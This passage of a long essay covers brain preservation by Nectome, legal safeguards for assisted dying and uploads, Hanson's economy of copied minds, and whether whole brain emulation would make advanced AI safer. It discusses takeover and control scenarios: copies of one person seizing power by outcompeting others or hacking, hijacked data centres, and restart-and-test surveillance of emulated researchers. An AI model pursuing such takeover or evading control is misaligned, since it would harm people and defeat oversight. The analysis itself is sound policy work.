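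Nectome's technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, through the blood vessels to bind proteins and other large molecules in place. They also add antifreeze chemicals and plan to store the body at -32°C. An earlier version of the method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. The technicians must work quickly because the brain's blood vessels clog soon after the heart stops. In *Less Dead*, Aurelia Song (2026) puts the limit at twelve minutes after a quick death, so Nectome works only with people who schedule a medically assisted death.

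Nectome's plan became public in 2018 and was badly received. One founder said that the experience would be "identical to physician-assisted suicide", according to Electronic Specifier's *New form of transcendence*. Center for Genetics and Society's *What if we told you we could back up your mind?* criticized the company's website for never mentioning the need for a pre-arranged death. *Mind uploading company will kill you* (2018), a post on the blog NeuroDojo, called the business "exploitative and vile". Nectome had nothing to sell yet, but 25 people had put down refundable deposits of $10,000 to join a waiting list.

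*MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the MIT Media Lab then ended its subcontract with Nectome. MIT gave scientific reasons in a statement quoted by Startups Magazine, saying that nobody knew whether any method preserves all the molecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness. The journalist Antonio Regalado, quoted in the NeuroDojo post, noted that the statement didn't mention the worry about encouraging suicide.

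Nectome's defenders say its procedure doesn't end anyone's life. In *Nectome*, his account of a March 2026 visit, Max Harms writes that clients would already be dying and would drink the drugs themselves, and that surgery would start only after a nurse had pronounced them dead. In *Huge leap for brain preservation*, the company's chief scientist says an independent doctor would write the prescription, and he calls Nectome "agnostic" about how revival might work.

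By spring 2026 Nectome was charging $250,000, with advance purchases from $20,000, but had not yet preserved a client. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reported in May that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers within months. Song writes in a post that "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival", but no one knows whether this is true. The company can show intact wiring in pigs and rats, but neuroscientists disagree about whether even a perfectly preserved brain could yield an emulation with its memories. A commenter on the post noted that the latest study used five pigs and failed on the first two.

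Harms, a supporter who bought two preservations, still gives a 75% chance that Nectome will lose significant parts of many early clients while it learns. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy and, as he understands it, did not die from the drugs that clients will swallow, which can take hours to work.

### The case for letting dying people try

Advocates of preservation argue that it gives a patient with weeks to live some chance of revival, perhaps a tiny one, while burial or cremation offers none. They say a ban would take away that chance without prolonging the patient's life, since assisted dying would remain legal.

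This is persuasive within limits, and it doesn't depend on believing in uploading. Epocrates describes a survey of physicians in which only 27.9% found eventual revival plausible, but 58.1% thought preservation compatible with compassionate care. A ban would also be awkward to draft. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical preservation of the brain for $45,000, with no assisted death required, and undertakers already embalm bodies with similar chemicals.

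The argument assumes that preservation doesn't affect when people die, but it might. People who expect preservation to work have a reason to die early, before illness damages the brain, and to forgo treatment that would have given them another year. Harms imagines patients doing this, and thinks about three quarters of Americans could qualify for an assisted death if they were willing to "shop around for pessimistic doctors". The chance of revival also carries risks. One of Song's commenters worried about waking under a cruel government or a hostile AI. Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would want to be cremated if such conditions arose.

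### What the law would have to cover

Assisted-dying law already does much of what a ban on scanning healthy people would do. Death with Dignity's *Media Kit 2026* (2026) lists 13 states and Washington, D.C., where assisted dying is legal. According to Compassion & Choices' *An Introduction to Medical Aid in Dying* (2024), it is open in Oregon to terminally ill, mentally capable adults who take the drugs themselves. Two doctors must agree that the patient has under six months to live, and Harms describes a normal wait of fifteen days between the first and last spoken requests. The Hospitalist's *Traveling To Die* reports that Oregon and Vermont dropped their residency rules in 2023. Clients can therefore come from anywhere.

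These rules exclude some of the people with the most to gain. Someone with early Alzheimer's may have years to live and so doesn't qualify. By the time they are close to death, they may have lost both the memories they wanted to save and the capacity to consent. Preservation companies will therefore have a motive to lobby for looser rules. Legislators can reasonably refuse until there is much better evidence that preservation works, because if it doesn't, these patients would lose years of life.

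Harms says Nectome might give clients a list of doctors who are comfortable with its work. A doctor who depends on these referrals is less independent than the law intends, even if the company never pays the doctor. States could require at least one of the two doctors to have no connection with the company.

Ordinary fraud law suits this product poorly. The customer pays and dies before anything can go wrong, and the company may be gone before anyone learns whether its promises were true. Nectome says it will set aside enough from each sale for 100 years of storage, but it had no such fund in March 2026 because it had preserved nobody. A sensible rule would put the money in a trust that the company can't touch, require outsiders to inspect each preserved brain, and forbid sellers to promise survival. Sellers should tell clients in plain writing that no one has ever revived a preserved person,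 and that many philosophers think an upload would be somebody else.

A patient's consent to uploading covers the upload only if the two are the same person. Otherwise, the patient has consented on behalf of someone else, who will wake up inside a computer under terms they never agreed to. The upload should therefore be able to withdraw consent, including consent to keep running.

The upload will also need a legal status. Chalmers thinks it natural that DigiDave, the upload, has some rights, but not the claim that BioDave, the surviving original, has to Dave's possessions and friends. A court could avoid deciding whether an upload is the same person by treating every emulation as a new one, with its own protection against deletion and forced labour. Dave could still leave it his house in his will. But a convicted murderer could then escape a sentence by uploading. In *Propositions Concerning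 Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that closely related digital minds might share rights and responsibilities, much as people today answer for what they did years ago. The murderer's upload could then be held responsible, though it is less clear how to punish a thousand copies for one crime.

### Hanson's economy of copies

The risks discussed so far fall on people who choose to upload. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which working emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems", are cheap to copy and governments mostly don't interfere. Such a world would affect everyone, including people who never upload.

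Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50,000 a year, and running another copy of her costs $5,000 a year in hardware, power and cooling. Somebody will make a second copy and offer it for $45,000. Someone else will offer a third for less, and this will continue until the wage is close to $5,000. Human accountants will have to compete at that wage, which is too low to live on.

Cheap copying also speeds up growth. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, so the number of machines increases faster than the number of people to use them. Once factories can also make the computers that run the workers, labour and capital grow together. Hanson guesses that the economy might then double every month or so, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now.

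Humans lose their wages but start out owning nearly everything, and they can live on income from shares, land and patents. If the economy doubled monthly for a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold. Even if the human share of wealth fell to 1% in that time, humans would be about 40 times richer on average.

Hanson sees several reasons not to stop this. A ban would have to hold almost everywhere, because any country that allowed ems would soon dwarf the rest. He also denies that subsistence wages mean misery. Most people in history lived near subsistence, and he thinks most of their lives were worth living. Ems needn't feel hunger or fall ill, and they could have virtual palaces for very little money. Since there might be trillions of them, Hanson thinks it would be hard to justify preventing their lives to protect the comfort of today's few billion humans.

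The point about bans is strong once ems exist but weak before then, because a handful of governments could delay the first human emulation while the field is still so small. The point about trillions of lives convinces only people who think that creating a happy person benefits that person. Many philosophers reject that view and would say we owe nothing to ems who are never created. The scenario also assumes that ems, rather than AI built from scratch, become the cheapest workers.

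### Who gets poor, and who gets copied

Even if humans are rich on average, Hanson accepts that people without savings, insurance or generous relatives could starve, and he favours arranging insurance in advance. A government could also give each citizen a share of the national capital before ems arrive, or tax the em economy afterwards. Keeping every living human in comfort would take a tiny fraction of an economy 4,000 times the size of today's. But if ems could claim the same support, Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal income would require limits on copying, since anyone could create new claimants. Restricting the income to humans avoids this problem, but it discriminates between minds by what they are made of, which Bostrom and Shulman think is generally wrong when the minds are otherwise alike.

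Whether humans would keep their capital is a harder question. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because ems will rely on the same laws to protect their own, and because workers today rarely rob pensioners even though they could. The best objection, from Bostrom and Shulman, is that if revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical rate but digital minds live through history much faster, a human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so a person who retired for thirty years would need their property rights to last through 30,000 years of em politics, far longer than any legal system has survived. Hanson thinks the age of em might last only a year or two, but even two years would feel like 2,000 to the ems in charge.

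Employers would choose whom to copy. Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than about a thousand people, picked for being extremely productive. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant person could copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass", with every copy consenting. Hanson can reply that selection should favour contented workers, because people who love their work will do it best. That might be true in jobs that need enthusiasm, but for dull or degrading work an employer may do just as well with someone who can't say no, and an inspector would learn very little from that person's agreement. A cap on the number of copies from any one person would address this directly. It would also protect elections, since a rich candidate could otherwise copy a loyal supporter a million times.

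### Humanity continued or replaced

Suppose that everyone on Earth chose destructive uploading over the next century. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, eight billion people would still be alive, running on computers. If a person is a living organism, they would all have died and been replaced by imitations, even though the machines, the conversations and the economy would be exactly the same. In that case, if the uploads weren't conscious, there would be no one left. If they were conscious, the world might still be good, as a world of our grandchildren can be good without us, but nobody who had wanted to go on living would have done so.

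In Hanson's world, most people are never copied, which changes the effect of the identity question. Even if an em is the same person whose brain it came from, a trillion ems copied from a thousand people continue only a thousand lives. The rest of humanity would be only their ancestors or pensioners. On the optimistic view of uploading, mass uploading would therefore count as survival for the people uploaded, but it would not help those whom employers chose not to copy.

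The question of whether a copy is a separate person would also matter in routine work. Hanson imagines ems splitting off copies that work for a few hours and then stop, and he expects ems to regard this as forgetting an afternoon. McKenzie and colleagues report that supporters of emulation disagree. Some hold that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is a death. On this view, Hanson's economy would routinely kill billions of people. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable if the memories persist.

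People may stop asking these questions long before anyone answers them. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have gradual uploads and seem unchanged, doubts about their survival will look faintly ridiculous. He may well be right about how people will react, but the friends would seem unchanged whether or not they had survived. Economic pressure would also push people toward uploading. A worker who uploads because wages have fallen below the price of food, and because software can live more cheaply, has not chosen freely. Whatever else governments decide, they could forbid anyone to make uploading a condition of a job, a loan or public support, and could guarantee humans enough income to refuse.

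## Whether emulation would make advanced AI safer or more dangerous

Hanson's scenario assumes that working emulations arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some people who fear AGI would welcome that order because an emulated person would start out with human values, which nobody knows how to guarantee in AI designed or trained from scratch. Others think emulation would bring dangers of its own, or that the research would help companies build AGI sooner without ever producing an emulation.

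### Who controls the computers

Gizmodo, reporting on Sandberg's work, warned that people could make bootleg copies of digital minds. A thief who copied an emulated engineer would have a skilled worker for the cost of running the copy, and the original and her employer might never find out.

A thief also needs computing power to run a stolen emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends heavily on how easy computing power is to steal. If owners can enforce their property rights over it, emulation should be comparatively safe. If they can't, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. A hijacked data centre would be more dangerous than it is today, because the hijacker could use it to run perhaps thousands of copies of a skilled hacker, who could go on to hijack other data centres.

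Whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that if computers are secure, publishing the technology makes it safer, presumably because no single group can then get far ahead. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour open methods and free software because they see some reason to think computers can be secured. But they wrote in 2014, before AI systems could find and exploit software flaws unaided, and it is now harder to be confident that defenders will win. Because a laboratory can publish a secret later but can't take back a leak, there is good reason to keep scans and working models of individual people private, even if the tools are public.

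Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation needs its own data centre, their numbers will grow slowly and people will have time to adjust. If a cheap computer can already run an emulation when the technology arrives, there could be billions of them within months. This is an argument against a long moratorium, since computers would keep improving while it lasted.

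They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More emulations would then exist at the start, which might make it harder for copies of a few people to dominate.

### Four thousand years of preparation

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents the case she and Carl Shulman developed for building emulation before AGI. Countries racing to build AGI have a reason to skimp on safety. Salamon imagines a country with a four-year lead, the lead she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If that country gets emulation first and can run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than humans, they will have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AGI safe before the rival catches up.

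Emulations might have other advantages as researchers. They would speed up as processors did, so computers would not seem to them to be getting faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they experimented with. They could live indefinitely, which might make them more careful about the future. Governments could also prepare rules for them in advance, because they would be more or less like people.

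Some of Salamon's suggestions are grim. Operators could repeatedly restart the same person from a saved state to test how she behaves, then use copies of her only in roles where she is predictable. Salamon compares this to the panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it. Those objections probably should prevent it, since the practice is much like what OpenMind does to Emma in Bradley and Saad's story.

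Salamon does not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, faster emulated ones can design it sooner. A clan of copies of one person might take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Competition might also favour minds that keep their job skills and lose everything else people value. Emulation would therefore lead either to AGI or to a permanent halt in research. Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but she is unsure whether anyone can make it arrive before AGI.

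Her argument is hard to combine with Eckersley and Sandberg's, because gaining 4,000 years of research requires plentiful, very fast computers, while a gradual transition requires slow ones. On slow computers, a four-year lead might add only a few years of extra thought. A government that feared its rival would gain 4,000 years of research would also have a strong reason to steal the scans or attack the data centres, so emulation could start an arms race as easily as calm one.

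### Two dangerous transitions

Nick Bostrom weighed the arguments on both sides in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts his main considerations. Some of these favour emulation. People have long experience of understanding human minds, so they may find an emulation easier to interpret than other AI. An emulation might also keep the motives of the person it copies. And human emulation should come with some warning, since researchers will almost certainly emulate a worm first.

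An emulation's human motives are only partly reassuring. People can be selfish and cruel, and even a kind person's motives might not last once that person runs as software.

Bostrom's first worry is that brain research might produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation. Scans could teach engineers enough to build this kind of AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any particular one. Bostrom considers it less safe than other kinds of AI. It could have some of the brain's abilities without its motives.

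His other worry is that someone would probably still build a more capable de novo AI after emulations arrived, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to de novo AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it cuts the later risk from 20% to about 11% or less. It would have to cut that risk further to make up for the chance that the research produces neuromorphic AI instead.

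For these reasons, 80,000 Hours favours research on how to govern emulation but isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good. It sees a strong case for research to speed up emulation only if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

### Proposals to go faster

Rapid progress in AI has made some people want to speed up work on emulation. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023) describes a workshop to which the technology non-profit invited thirty researchers to consider whether doing so could reduce the risk from AI. The organisers said this would work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a lot, and the hurry did not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants' views on timing varied greatly, and a speaker from Nectome discussed uploading a human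 within five years.

One speaker, David Dalrymple, described his proposal, which assumed a much larger budget, as the first concrete plan he had seen that might achieve human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The host of the 2023 discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* said the plan's appeal was that it would run alignment researchers faster, whereas other plans try to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive.

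Dalrymple estimated during the discussion that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If X-rays from particle accelerators could be used instead, the imaging equipment might cost only $3 billion. Both figures are rough, and the gap between them depends mostly on whether scientists can infer a neuron's membrane proteins from its shape. The host also recalled Dalrymple's warning that an upload might be unable to form new memories. Such an upload would make a poor alignment researcher, however fast it ran, because it couldn't remember its earlier results.

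In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) presents Eon's argument that emulation would make advanced AI safer. He says that a few laboratories are building "opaque AI systems" while everyone else hopes they are aligned. He argues that a good upload would be aligned because it has "your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions", and that it would also be editable and faster than a human.

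Editing weakens this argument, because an upload's values are reliable only while it still resembles the person it was copied from. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once someone starts editing them. Andregg lists a second purpose for emulation, discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented", which are what someone would need to build neuromorphic AI.

### Too late and too expensive

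*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed reply to these proposals. The post first argues that emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI. It predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, whereas Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well. As djbinder reads that forecast, even this emulation would be unable to learn.

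AGI would speed up work on whole brain emulation, but the biological experiments would still take time. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. By djbinder's estimates, working out how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. The whole project would probably take more than a year. Finishing in six months would be very optimistic and would require about $10 billion of equipment.

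Emulations would also be expensive to run. A human brain has about 170 trillion connections, and the computer must hold the state of each one in fast memory. Even after dropping many of the weakest connections, djbinder estimates that this takes about 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It could run at no more than about five times human speed, because all the chips have to synchronise after every tiny step of simulated time. The equivalent of an hour of human thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

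At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give emulations 20 years of thinking time, not 4,000. Emulations would also be scarce. The post projects about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, which could run only 5,000 emulations even if they were used for nothing else. Such gradual change would reassure Eckersley and Sandberg, but emulations would be too few and too slow to win a race against AI.

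All of these figures are rough estimates that djbinder made with help from the AI model Claude. The post gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. An emulation could need far fewer chips if engineers could train a smaller model to reproduce what it does, though nobody knows whether such a model would keep matching the emulation for months or years. Chips will get cheaper, but that would make AI cheaper too. At present, the chips needed for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

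Cost would matter less if emulations were uniquely trustworthy, but djbinder also doubts that they would be. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has ever faced. Engineers can see far more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and they can learn about human values by asking living people. This part of the argument is less convincing than the part about cost. Engineers can inspect a model without knowing its goals, and a person's long record of good behavior is some evidence of how their copy would behave, to the extent that the copy is accurate.

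The remaining hope is that governments halt AI development long enough to finish an emulation. djbinder puts a 10% chance on emulations being useful for safety and a 10% chance on a halt if they are, or 1% for both. Spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by only about nine days, because AGI would redo most of the work. Those days matter only if the halt would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready, which djbinder gives a 0.3% chance. If having emulations in time cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

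The two 10% figures are guesses, and raising both to 50% would make the estimated benefit 25 times larger. Even then, the benefit would be under one in ten thousand, so the conclusion that more funding now would add little safety is fairly robust. The argument is weaker when applied to bans, since a ban could delay emulation by many years.

### The danger of half an emulation

Some critics think emulation research would do more harm than good, because researchers would have to emulate parts of a brain before they could emulate a whole one. A project might learn how a type of neuron stores information, or how a patch of cortex learns, many years before it could copy a person. AI companies have more money and engineers than emulation projects, so they would use such discoveries sooner. The critics add that human values probably depend on nearly the whole brain working properly, while a fragment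 could be enough to make an AI more capable. They conclude that the research would do harm until it fully succeeded, and that most projects that made progress would stop before then.

Filling gaps with machine learning could make this worse. One proposal at Foresight's workshop, estimated to cost $10 million, was to film a mouse throughout its life, train a neural network to act like it, and then check the network against a scan of the mouse's brain. Such a network may behave correctly for reasons unrelated to how the mouse's brain works. With a human, the result could be a capable mind that seemed like the original for half a minute and then became less and less like it.

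Sandberg and Randal Koene of Carboncopies are less worried. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from Carboncopies, reports their conclusion that emulation research may not help AI research much, because emulation does not have to depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. Their conclusion is plausible for scanning. Some researchers who fear brain-inspired AI still support brain mapping, because it might show how the older parts of the brain produce feelings such as compassion. The conclusion is less plausible for the work that remains. The fly's wiring diagram is complete, but a fly emulation isn't, partly because nobody knows the rules by which its neurons change, and an AI company would want those rules too.

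The post by djbinder gives a much smaller estimate of the danger. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two of the major deep learning advances it lists: the original idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for processing images. djbinder guesses that neuroscience now accounts for about 3% of AI progress. An extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so AGI would arrive less than a day sooner for each year that it is away. The post's range is a fifth of a day to four days.

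These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The estimate extrapolates from the past, when neuroscience had little to offer, and concerns a modest investment, while the critics describe a project that has come close to working. Ordinary brain mapping today probably does almost nothing to speed up AI, but the estimate doesn't show that the same is true of a programme on the scale of Dalrymple's.

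Researchers also disagree about whether borrowing from the brain is dangerous at all. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by researchers at the Amaranth Foundation, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere, recommends exploring it as a way to make AI safer. Its suggestions include training AI systems on brain data, imitating the brain's architecture, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI. None of this requires a whole emulation, so it could help much sooner. But some of it is partial emulation, which is what the critics want to avoid. Using neuroscientists' methods to study existing AI carries the least risk, because it doesn't add any of the brain's abilities to a machine.

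### Emulation first in late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a worm's nervous system, while AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years.

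Emulation will therefore not come first unless AI development stops or stalls. A halt imposed today might have to last for decades. One imposed just after AGI might need to last only a year or two, because AGI could do much of the work. But governments would then be relying on AGI to help build its own replacement, even though they didn't trust it. Without a halt, banning human emulation would barely reduce AI safety.

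The fear that partial emulation will speed up AI is also weaker than it was. Companies that are already close to AGI have little need to learn how the brain works. They would need to if current methods stopped improving, but emulation would then also have more time to catch up. The main hope for emulation and the main fear about it both depend on AI progress slowing down.

Any agreement to halt AI would therefore have to specify whether it covers emulation. If it exempted anything called emulation, companies could keep building neuromorphic AI under that name. If it banned emulation too, it would remove the only plausible chance for emulation to arrive before advanced AI. A compromise would allow brain mapping and contained animal emulations, but forbid using their findings about how brains learn to build or train other AI systems.
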